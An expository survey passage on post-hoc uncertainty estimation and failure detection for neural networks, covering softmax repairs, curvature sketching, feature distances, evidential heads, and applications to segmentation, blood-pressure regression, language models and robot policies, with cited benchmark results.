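Failing to separate the two kinds of uncertainty causes problems after a scan is rejected, when the clinic has to choose between asking a specialist and repeating the scan. If the epistemic score is high on every doubtful scan, the clinic will send specialists blurred images that they can't read either. A developer who wants to reject mainly avoidable errors also needs an accurate epistemic score for each input.

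Average scores may be more useful than individual ones. On ImageNet, the ensemble's average epistemic score fell as the training set grew and hardly changed with label noise, so it could help a developer judge whether more data is reducing the model's uncertainty. For a single rejected scan, the clinic can first repeat the scan, which is the cheaper remedy. If the new image is sharper and the total uncertainty drops, blur probably caused the high score. If the image is sharp and the score stays high, the scan should go to a specialist.

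## What can be added to a network that may not be retrained?

Suppose the clinic's network has passed a clinical trial, and a regulator has approved the exact version tested. Retraining it to get better uncertainty scores would produce a different network, which the clinic would have to test again. A post-hoc estimator avoids this because it computes uncertainty scores for a trained network without changing its weights.

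The estimators that can be added depend on which parts of the network and its data the developer can access. A developer who bought the network may see only its outputs, while one who built it can also use its internal features (the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each input), its gradients and the training data.

| Addition | What it reads for each prediction | Data needed to set it up | Can it change the class? |
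|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling or logit normalisation | Logits | A few hundred labelled examples | No |
| Feature distance or density | Internal features | Training data | No |
| Learned error head | Internal features | Labelled examples on which the network makes errors | No |
| Last-layer Laplace | Internal features and logits | Training data | Occasionally |
| Curvature sketching | Gradients of the outputs | Training data | No |
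| Dirichlet meta-model | Features from all layers | Training data | Yes |
| Evidential Transformation Network | Last hidden features and logits | A small labelled set | Not in its scalar form |

An estimator that can change the predicted class is still usable, because the developer can keep the approved network's class and take only the score from the estimator. The score must then refer to the class the approved network predicted. Suppose the approved network outputs "healthy", and the estimator gives "healthy" a probability of 0.1 and "tumour" 0.9. A detector that used the estimator's maximum probability as its confidence would accept the prediction with a confidence of 0.9. The right uncertainty score is one minus the probability of "healthy", which gives an uncertainty of 0.9, so the detector should reject the prediction.

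Fixing the class also makes failure AUROC and normalised AURC fair comparisons, because every score faces the same errors.

### Repairing the softmax score

The least demanding repairs need only the logits. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested such repairs on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned each repair on 5,000 labelled images from the validation set, evaluated it on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits.

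One repair is temperature scaling. Developers usually choose its constant $T$ to give the true labels the highest likelihood, but Cattelan and Silva also tried the $T$ with the best AURC. Their other main repair is logit normalisation. It subtracts the mean logit $\mu$ from every logit and divides by the size of the resulting vector. The confidence score is the largest entry:

$$s(x)=\frac{\max_k\,(z_k-\mu)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

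The developer tunes only $p$. If $p$ is large, the biggest entries dominate the denominator and the many small ones hardly count.

Two made-up inputs to a classifier with 1,000 classes show why this can help. For input A, the top logit is 8, the second is 2 and the other 998 are all 1. For input B, the top two logits are 8 and 7, and the other 998 are all −2.

| Confidence score | Input A | Input B |
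|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, $T=1$ | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Maximum softmax probability, $T=0.5$ | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Normalised maximum logit, $p=5$ | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No other class is nearly as probable as input A's top class, but 998 tiny probabilities add up to almost half of the total, so plain softmax ranks A as the more uncertain input. Both repairs reverse this ranking. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the small logits mean in a particular network, so the tuning uses labelled data.

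These are the normalised AURC values for two of the 84 networks (lower is better).

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| With $T$ chosen for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| With $T$ chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation reduced the normalised AURC by 62%. Using the gap between the top two logits as the score, which needs no tuning, reduced it by more than half. On VGG16, no repair was better than plain softmax and some were worse. Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably. For the rest, a developer can compare the normalised score with softmax on the tuning images and keep softmax.

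In the comparison of 523 classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. After the repair, it was 98% accurate on the 55% of images it was most confident about. So its logits contained the information needed to rank its errors, but the softmax formula had obscured it. After tuning, the AURC of the 84 networks depended almost entirely on their accuracy. This supports choosing the more accurate of two networks, but only after repairing the scores of both.

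The networks that gained most were generally underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training with soft labels, but had not confirmed this. One such method is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to all the others. Choosing $T$ to maximise likelihood gave the best calibration but only small gains in ranking, and the normalised scores that ranked best sometimes had worse calibration. A clinic that wants both good calibration and good ranking can show its doctors the calibrated probability and apply its threshold to the normalised score.

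Normalisation needed fewer than 500 labelled images on ImageNet to come close to its best result, and fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. The gains also carried over to shifted images without new tuning. At the second of five corruption levels, the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network fell from 81% to 59%. To get back to 81% on the accepted images, the system could keep 52% of them with plain softmax and 59% with the normalised logit. (These coverages come from the labels of the corrupted images. A developer without such labels would have the better ranking but wouldn't know where to put the threshold.)

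### Laplace and sketches of the curvature

Last-layer Laplace runs the training data through the frozen network once. After that, each prediction needs only the features $\phi(x)$ that enter the last layer. In the Kronecker-factored version, if we ignore the prior, the variance of each logit is proportional to $\phi(x)^{\top}A^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $A$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}$ over the training data. The estimator therefore lowers confidence when the features are large in directions that were rare in training.

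In the earlier tests, Laplace had no clear advantage over softmax at ranking errors. One reason may be that most of those errors had ordinary features.

A Gaussian over all the weights could respond to more kinds of unfamiliar input, but its covariance matrix is too large to store. Curvature sketching keeps only the directions in weight space that mattered most for the training data. Let $J(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, and let the columns of $U$ be the $k$ most important directions. For a network with one output, the score is

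$$\lVert J(x)\rVert^2-\lVert U^{\top}J(x)\rVert^2$$

which is the part of the gradient that lies outside the stored directions. A high score means that the prediction depends on combinations of weights that the training data barely constrained.

For example, the training data for the logistic model with two features all had $x_2=0$, so they constrained only the first weight, and $U$ contains only that direction. The gradient of the logit is $(x_1,x_2)$, so the score is $x_1^2+x_2^2-x_1^2=x_2^2$. The input (1, 3) scores 9, but (10, 0) scores zero no matter how far it is from the training data.

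*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents a version called SCOD. It measures how much a change in the weights would alter the predicted probabilities rather than the logits, so in the logistic model it multiplies the score by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Multiplying by it brings the score closer to an estimate of the chance of error, but also lowers the score of a confident mistake.

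SCOD finds the important directions in one pass through the training data, which took less than 30 minutes for 30,000 images and a network with 11 million weights. At prediction time it needs a backward pass for every output. A plain CIFAR-10 network with five outputs took 11 milliseconds per image, while SCOD took 141, or 57 when it used only the last layers.

Nearly all the tests measured out-of-distribution detection. SCOD separated CIFAR-10 photographs from those of another dataset with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.922 for the entropy of the softmax output. Using only the last layers raised SCOD's AUROC to 0.932. Sharma and colleagues ran one test on actual errors, with a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The network was trained only on images from clear mornings and tested on images from the whole day. SCOD separated large errors from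 small ones about as well as a deep ensemble and better than the other post-hoc methods. But this network doesn't output probabilities, so the test can't show whether SCOD improves on softmax.

Memory is the other obstacle. For a network with 200 million weights, 100 directions take up 20 billion numbers, or 80 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses each direction as soon as it is computed, using a random projection that approximately preserves lengths. If each compressed direction has a million entries, the stored data shrink to about 1.2 gigabytes. The number of entries needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

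Miani and colleagues gave each method enough memory for three copies of the network. Their score detected outliers better than the alternatives on most pairs of datasets, because the compression let it keep more directions, but its detection was still often poor. On ImageNet, the AUROC for classes held out of training ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. An AUROC below 0.5 means that unfamiliar images usually got lower scores than familiar ones. The paper does not include a softmax baseline or test whether the score detects the network's errors, so developers have no published evidence that it would reduce silent failures.

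### Distances between features

Another group of estimators asks whether an input's features resemble those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis score computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. Its uncertainty is the distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the usual spread:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,\big(z(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(z(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

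where $z(x)$ is the feature vector. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another has 0.25, being 2 units from the mean adds 1 to the score for the first and 16 for the second. DDU fits a separate Gaussian to each class and uses the total density at $z(x)$, with a low density meaning high uncertainty.

A distance can predict errors poorly even when it describes the features perfectly. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian features with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction.

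| Features of the input | Mahalanobis score | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |
| (2, 3) | 9 | 0.03% |

The first input lies halfway between the classes, so the classifier's prediction is no better than a guess. The second input is unusual but clearly belongs to the second class. A detector that rejects the input with the larger distance discards a nearly certain prediction and keeps the guess. The density ranks the two inputs in the same wrong order.

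Postels, Segu and colleagues measured how well such scores separate errors from correct predictions when images are corrupted, in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). They used 50-layer residual networks, five training runs per method, and test sets that mixed clean images with images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths. The table shows failure AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
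|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 |

DDU was far worse than softmax entropy even on the mixed test set, which should have favoured it because many of the errors were on corrupted images, where a score that only detects corruption would still flag them. SNGP, which replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax. Postels and colleagues note that it was also the only one to derive its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities. Features contain much information unrelated to whether the answer is right, and a density depends on all of it.

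DDU and SNGP both constrain the network during training, so neither is purely post-hoc. A developer can fit DDU's density to a frozen network, but these results give little reason to use it alone as an error detector. It makes more sense as an addition to the softmax score where new classes are common.

### Heads that learn to predict errors

A learned error head is a small network that takes the frozen classifier's features as input and directly estimates the chance of an error, which is the quantity Chow's rule needs. It is trained on examples of the classifier's right and wrong predictions. In principle, it can find patterns that no formula on the logits would, for example that the clinic's classifier often fails on scans from one particular machine.

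A head trained to predict the classifier's errors needs enough errors to learn from. The training data contain few if the classifier fits nearly all of its training labels. On 10,000 new images, a classifier with 99% accuracy makes about 100 errors. A head with one weight for each of 2,048 features would have to learn more than 2,000 parameters from those errors, whereas logit normalisation has to learn one. The head also learns which familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong, and this may not carry over to a new hospital.

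Such heads have a mixed record. In FD-Shifts, ConfidNet did much worse than softmax on the wildlife photographs. Cattelan and Silva also cite 2023 work by Feng and colleagues on classifiers trained jointly with their own confidence output. In some of the best of these systems, using the maximum softmax probability instead of that output improved selective classification.

Evidential outputs can also be fitted to a finished network. The Dirichlet meta-model reads the features of all the layers and outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The Evidential Transformation Network of Chun and colleagues is smaller. It reads the last hidden features and outputs a distribution over a positive factor $a$, which multiplies all the logits. The Dirichlet parameters are

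$$\alpha_k=\log\!\left(1+e^{a z_k}\right)+b_k$$

where the $b_k$ are learned constants. The method averages the predictions from several sampled values of $a$, and about ten samples were enough.

With logits (4, 1, 0) and every $b_k=1$, a factor of 2 gives parameters of about (9.0, 3.1, 1.7) and an uncertainty $u$ of 0.22. A factor of 10 gives (41, 11, 1.7) and 0.06. Two inputs with identical logits can therefore get different scores if their hidden features differ, which isn't possible with temperature scaling. A positive factor preserves the order of the logits, so the chosen class stays the same as long as the constants $b_k$ are equal. If they differ, the developer should take the class from the original network.

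Chun and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, fitting them on 5% of the training set. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct predictions as the positive class.

| Method | Accuracy | Maximum probability | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.69% | 98.93% | – |
| Laplace | 89.05% | 98.66% | – |
| Dirichlet meta-model | 87.10% | 98.46% | 96.83% |
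| Evidential Transformation Network | 90.70% | 98.99% | 98.41% |

The new method and the ensemble are practically tied. For both evidential methods, the total evidence was worse at ranking errors than the maximum probability from the same network. It was also worse for the Evidential Transformation Network on ImageNet, where total evidence scored 85.29% and maximum probability scored 88.04%. This is unsurprising because ordinary labels don't determine the total evidence.

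The other ImageNet results are hard to use. The deep ensemble's accuracy was 27% and the meta-model's 2.5%, compared with nearly 80% for the new method, so the competing classifiers were already very inaccurate before their failure detection was scored. Chun and colleagues attribute the low accuracies to the small fitting set, and the meta-model was designed for use with the full training data. The table also gives Laplace a score of 0.13% at an accuracy of 69.81%, which is impossible because even the worst possible ranking would score about 48%.

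The comparison has no row for the untouched softmax probability either. The closest substitute is a separate test that multiplied every logit by the same constant. On ImageNet, the maximum probability detected errors slightly better with this scaling than with the Evidential Transformation Network, but the Evidential Transformation Network was much better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The constant is the better first choice for a developer who only needs to detect errors.

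### Feature collapse

All of these estimators depend on the information about the input that the frozen network retains. A classifier learns to discard information that doesn't help separate its training classes, so it may give an unfamiliar image almost the same features as a familiar one. Researchers call this feature collapse. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as a cat. If two images have identical features, $z(x)=z(x')$, then $g(z(x))=g(z(x'))$ for every function $g$. A method that uses only those features therefore can't separate the two images, whether it adjusts the logits, applies last-layer Laplace, measures feature distance or trains a new head, however much data the developer has for fitting it.

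Estimators that use earlier layers can sometimes avoid this limit. Weight decay sets the weights of the pixels that were black in every training image to zero, so lighting one of them changes neither the features nor any last-layer score. But the gradient with respect to that pixel's weights is no longer zero, and it points in a direction that the training data never constrained, so a curvature score over all the layers would rise. That isn't necessarily an advantage, since the pixel has no effect on the prediction, which may still be right. In SCOD's CIFAR-10 test, the version restricted to the last layers did better.

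The usual way to prevent collapse is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many networks consist of residual blocks that compute $x+g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the change in its input, with $c$ below 1, the distance between any two inputs after the block is at least $1-c$ times the distance before it. With $c=0.5$ and four blocks, at least a sixteenth of the original distance remains, so different inputs can't have identical features.

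Wizgall and colleagues retrained eight kinds of neural network with spectral normalisation and measured the benefit on their regression tasks with known uncertainty. For the four methods that compute their score from a single network's features, the score's rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, which they tested as a control, raised it by at most half as much. For the Laplace methods, the gain grew with network depth. Ensembles and dropout didn't benefit, because their scores come from disagreement between predictions.

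An approved network can't get this improvement, because the constraint has to be applied during training. It's also uncertain how much the constraint helps with images, where the distance between two sets of pixels is only weakly related to whether they show the same thing. Postels and colleagues varied the constraint's strength in networks for handwritten digits and found no clear relation between that strength and how well the scores ranked errors.

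A developer can check for collapse before choosing an estimator. To do so, they collect examples of the unfamiliar inputs the system is likely to meet and train a classifier to separate them from familiar ones using only the frozen features. If a flexible classifier with plenty of examples can't separate the two, an unsupervised score on those features won't either.

If the approved network may not be retrained, the signal has to come from outside it. A second network that processes the raw image learns its own features and may keep information that the approved network discards. The clinic can run both networks and reject a scan when they disagree, without changing the approved network's predictions. A second network trained on different data should expose more errors than a retrained copy of the approved one, as ALIGN did for the ResNet-50, but it will probably also raise more false alarms.

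## Do the findings hold for segmentation, regression, language models and robot policies?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, the answer is either right or wrong, and the softmax output includes a probability for that answer. Most other tasks lack at least one of these features. A segmentation network gives a separate answer for every point in a scan. A blood-pressure estimate is never exactly right, a language model can word a correct answer in many ways, and a robot can fail a task it has just completed from the same starting position. Anyone comparing estimators on these tasks first has to decide what counts as a failure and how to get one score per case.

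### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every voxel (a small cube) of a three-dimensional scan. Nearly every output contains some wrong voxels, so researchers usually define failure with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If the network marks 100 voxels as tumour, the true tumour has 120, and 88 voxels are in both, the Dice score is 2 × 88 / (100 + 120) = 0.8.

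In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans and to predict the tumour's grade and two genetic features. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 cases from two other collections. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was 0.70 or lower.

Each voxel has its own uncertainty score, but a radiologist needs one score per scan. The obvious way to get one is to average over the whole brain. Suppose a brain has 1.2 million voxels, all with zero entropy except some inside the predicted tumour, which have 0.6 nats each.

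| | Large tumour, good outline | Small tumour, poor outline |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels in the predicted tumour | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Uncertain voxels | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Average entropy over the brain | 0.0025 | 0.00075 |
| Average entropy over the predicted tumour | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Averaging uncertainty over the whole brain gives the well-outlined tumour the higher score, only because it is large and so has more boundary voxels. Averaging over the predicted tumour ranks the two scans correctly.

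The glioma scans showed the same effect. With Monte Carlo dropout, the whole-brain average had almost no correlation with the Dice score, while the average over the predicted tumour had a strong negative one. Averaged over the predicted tumour, the total uncertainty from 30 dropout passes separated failed outlines from acceptable ones with an AUROC of 0.95. This figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Mosquera Rojas and colleagues chose both the averaging region and the dropout rate based on results from the test cases. The score also misses a second tumour if the network confidently labels it as healthy tissue, because those voxels lie outside the predicted region.

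An ensemble can avoid voxel averaging by using the average Dice score between pairs of its members' outlines as the confidence score. Two outlines of 100 voxels each get 0.95 if they share 95 voxels and 0.40 if they share 40. In a benchmark on five public medical scan datasets, Zenk and colleagues (2024) found that this pairwise score detected failures better than the alternatives they tested. The score still misses a bad outline when all the members draw the same one.

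The glioma comparison included an ensemble of five networks, dropout, and an ensemble that also used dropout. Their failure AUROCs for segmentation were 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, too close to rank them. But the five-network ensemble produced fewer bad outlines, with a failure rate of 13% compared with 17% for dropout. As in image classification, the ensemble improved the predictions more than the ranking of errors. The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, the voxel probabilities from a single pass through one network, so we don't know whether any of the three methods improves on it.

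### Total and epistemic scores on the glioma scans

The same study compared the total uncertainty from dropout with its aleatoric and epistemic parts. The table shows failure AUROC.

| Task | Error rate | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Segmentation | 17% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

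The epistemic score was never better than the total. A part's share of the total didn't predict its usefulness either. In segmentation, the epistemic part made up most of the total, but the aleatoric part ranked failures just as well. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues cite *ValUES* (Kahl et al., 2024), a framework for testing segmentation uncertainty, which similarly found that methods which separated the two kinds of uncertainty in controlled settings did not necessarily do so on real data. The benefit of separating them also depended on the task, the dataset and the way pixel scores were combined.

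The network was 90% accurate at predicting 1p/19q co-deletion, a genetic change that affects treatment and prognosis, but that figure overstates how well it detected the change. Only 25 of the 230 test tumours with a known status had the co-deletion, and the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 56%. Together these figures imply that it found only about 3 of the 25 co-deletions, and that nearly all its errors were missed co-deletions.

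When a network almost always answers "no", its uncertainty rises with the probability it gives to "yes", so detecting its errors is nearly the same task as detecting the co-deletions. This explains why the failure AUROC (0.84) is so close to the network's AUROC for detecting the co-deletion (0.85). The clinic could get most of the benefit by lowering the network's probability threshold for answering "yes".

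The study used past cases and no doctor saw the scores, so it doesn't show whether they would help a doctor decide. It did test the idea of trusting a genetic prediction less if the network was also unsure about the tumour's outline. Uncertainty about the outline alone gave some information about errors in the other three predictions, with failure AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.68. But adding it to each prediction's own uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.01, apparently because the prediction's own uncertainty already contained most of that information.

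### Regression

A regression network predicts a number, so it has no softmax probability. The simplest substitute is to have the network output a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its prediction $\mu$ and train both with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value. A small variance makes the first term low but makes every error expensive, so the network learns to predict its own squared error. This is the quantity that Chow's rule needs when the loss is squared error, and it takes only one extra output.

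Ensembles and dropout add the disagreement between their predicted means to this variance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps when a network estimates blood pressure from ten seconds of a pulse-wave signal, which a light sensor on the skin can record. One test used new recordings from patients in the training data, and the other used 144 patients who were not in it.

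The table shows results for systolic pressure with the larger of two networks. The calibration error compares the predicted spread with the actual error in groups of predictions with similar variances. If the network predicts a spread of 10 mmHg in one group and the root mean squared error is 12 mmHg, that group contributes an error of 0.2.

| Method | Known patients: average error | Known patients: calibration error | New patients: average error | New patients: calibration error |
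|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance alone | 9.28 mmHg | 0.133 | 12.41 mmHg | 0.109 |
| Dropout | 8.38 mmHg | 0.062 | 12.54 mmHg | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of five | 8.64 mmHg | 0.103 | 12.32 mmHg | 0.041 |

Adding disagreement improved calibration in both tests. Dropout did better on known patients and the ensemble did better on new ones. The advantage depended on the network, however. With the smaller network, the calibration error on new patients was 0.046 for the predicted variance, 0.053 for dropout and 0.045 for the ensemble, so using five networks instead of one barely reduced the error.

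The predictions for new patients were also poor. Always guessing the median pressure in the training data gives an average error of 14.87 mmHg, only about 2.5 mmHg more than the networks' error. A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate can't make such a prediction much more useful, though it can show the user how uncertain the prediction is.

These metrics measure calibration and accuracy, not whether a score can be used to identify the worst estimates. To evaluate a failure detector, a developer can count errors above a tolerance, such as 15 mmHg, as failures and compute failure AUROC. Computing AURC with the average squared error instead of the error rate requires no tolerance.

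Recalibration helped less than its theory would suggest. Conformal prediction adjusts the width of a network's intervals until they contain a chosen share of the true values in a calibration set. With the larger network, the systolic intervals contained about 65% of the values for new patients before this adjustment and 59% after it, against a target of 68%. Coverage is guaranteed only if the calibration data resemble the test data. The calibration set had thousands of recordings, but they came from only 45 patients, none of whom were in the test set, so they give little information about how patients differ. Bench and colleagues suspect this mismatch caused the drop but can't rule out a problem in their implementation, and they draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

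Image regression has a similar problem. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson et al., 2023) tested common uncertainty methods on eight image datasets with realistic shifts. The methods were well calibrated without a shift, but all of them became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. Developers who combine several networks therefore still need labelled examples from the place where the system will run.

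### Language models

A failure in question answering is a wrong answer, and the simplest score is the probability of the answer's text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities.

Ensembles are rarely practical at this scale. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so an ensemble of five would need 700 gigabytes. The developer would also have to pretrain each model separately, and a developer who adapts someone else's model usually can't repeat the pretraining. Chun and colleagues add that the original training data may be unavailable, which also rules out post-hoc methods that need it.

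One substitute is to vary only a small part of the model. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, $B$ is a 4,096 × 8 matrix and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so the correction has only about 66,000 weights. A developer can train several adapters from different random starts and switch between them on one copy of the base model, or train one adapter and fit a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights alone.

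Both methods measure uncertainty about the correction and treat the base model as certain. If the base model learned a false fact that the new training data don't cover, every adapter may repeat it. Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is also discouraging. Seligmann and colleagues found no benefit from ensembles on text when all members started from the same pretrained weights.

The other substitute is to ask one model the same question several times. The model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so its answers differ. These answers may differ only in wording, so semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, and another language model is usually used to check this.

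| Answers and their probabilities | Most likely wording | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "Paris, France" 0.2, "Lyon" 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| "1912" 0.5, "1913" 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model looks less certain about the capital than about the year when each wording counts as a separate answer. When answers are grouped by meaning, it looks more certain about the capital, because 90% of the answers in the first row mean Paris.

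Farquhar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) found that semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than the entropy over wordings. That comparison doesn't show whether the extra samples are necessary. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (2024), Aichberger and colleagues used only the probability of one answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. They report that this score performed as well as the leading methods across several models and tasks. The score is the closest equivalent of the maximum softmax probability, so that simple baseline may be hard to beat in question answering too.

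Sampling repeatedly from a language model estimates the spread of that one model's predictions, much as softmax entropy does for an image classifier. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the weights, which stay the same across samples. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, and drawing more samples won't change that.

Chun and colleagues also applied their post-hoc evidential network to language models, and report better uncertainty estimates on question answering than other post-hoc methods achieved. This claim deserves some caution, because in their ImageNet results, scaling by a single constant detected errors slightly better than their network did. Such a method needs extra training partly because an ordinary language model's logits don't determine an amount of evidence. Adding 10 to each of the logits (4, 1, 0) leaves the softmax probabilities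 unchanged, so pretraining doesn't favor either set of logits. But when their formula converts the logits into evidence, with a scaling factor of 1 and a prior count of 1 per class, adding 10 lowers the uncertainty $u$ from 0.33 to 0.08.

### Agents that can ask questions

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to tell apart when a model can respond to its own uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues use the example of a user who asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, which the user hasn't given. Given only the text so far, no amount of training would remove this uncertainty, so it seems aleatoric. But the chatbot could remove it by asking for the country, so it also seems epistemic.

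Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made a similar argument in engineering, treating uncertainty as epistemic for as long as someone intended to reduce it. On that view, a chatbot's uncertainty becomes aleatoric when it stops asking questions, and epistemic again if it comes up with another one. The label would then depend on whether the chatbot plans to ask more questions, which no formula applied to the model's probabilities can determine.

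Ambiguous questions make up 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, according to earlier work that Kirchhof and colleagues cite. In another study they cite, the best model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

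Ambiguity affects the evaluation too. If the dataset lists only the American release date and the model gives the British one, the benchmark counts the answer as an error, though many users would consider it correct. A detector may then score lower for assigning that answer low uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful in training, especially for choosing which data to label, and that a number suits an automated system that has to accept or reject an answer. Their objection is therefore weakest for failure detection in the narrow sense of deciding whether to release an answer, where a total score can still be used. But an agent can't determine from a total score, or from the usual split into two scores, whether to ask the user, search for a document or pass the question to a person.

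### Robot policies

A robot policy turns what the robot observes into movements. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studied SmolVLA, a small policy that reads two camera images, a written instruction and the position of the robot's arm. In ten steps, SmolVLA turns random noise into a sequence of 50 movements, but it doesn't produce a probability that they will succeed.

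Failure means not completing the task. It depends heavily on chance, so the researchers ran each policy three times from each of 50 starting positions on ten simulated household tasks. They repeated the study with three training seeds.

Their estimator measures how close an observation is to the start of any demonstration, a recording of someone performing a task, in the policy's training data. It compares the policy's internal features $z$ with those of the $N$ demonstrations using a similarity $k$ that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance:

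$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

Here $k(z,Z)$ lists the similarities between the observation and the demonstrations, $K$ contains the similarities among the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This is the variance of a Gaussian process, and it can be computed without any record of successes or failures. With a single demonstration and $\lambda=0.001$, the formula reduces to $1-k^2/1.001$. The score is then 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of one kernel width and 0.98 at two.

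The team tried two versions, a context head on the features of the vision and language layers and an action head on the last features before the movements. They compared both with seven existing scores. The main comparison was with velocity-field disagreement, which trains a second policy and measures how much the two policies differ at each step. Action entropy, the spread of the movements that one policy samples, was the nearest equivalent to a softmax baseline.

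The scores were tested by referring the most uncertain starting positions to a supervisor, a policy with the same architecture trained on demonstrations of all the tasks. In the two referral columns below, 0 means no better than referring positions at random, and 1 means the best possible order in hindsight.

| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task success | Referral, all tasks together | Referral within each task |
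|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Context head | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Action head | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | – | 0.82 | 0.52 | – |

The two heads matched the pair of policies with much less compute. The context head scored 500 starting positions in 0.8 minutes of GPU time, compared with 38.8 minutes for velocity-field disagreement.

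However, the last row shows that simply counting a task's demonstrations worked about as well as any of the scores. At the first of the two stages that these figures average, the policies had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. They completed those three in 70% to 88% of runs and almost always failed the other seven. A score could do well just by recognising the seven untrained tasks. (A count needs to know which task the robot is doing, so it wouldn't help with a new kitchen or a new instruction, and a score based on features might.)

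Within a single task, all the scores were weak. The action head had the best failure AUROC, at 0.61. But 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed before the run can predict. Even ranking the positions by how much the supervisor had helped in one earlier run gave a referral score of only 0.27.

Keller and colleagues therefore created larger differences within each task. They trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the starting conditions, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. Referral within tasks worked much better, with scores of 0.46 for the action head and 0.40 for both the context head and velocity-field disagreement. The failure AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.79, 0.76 and 0.75.

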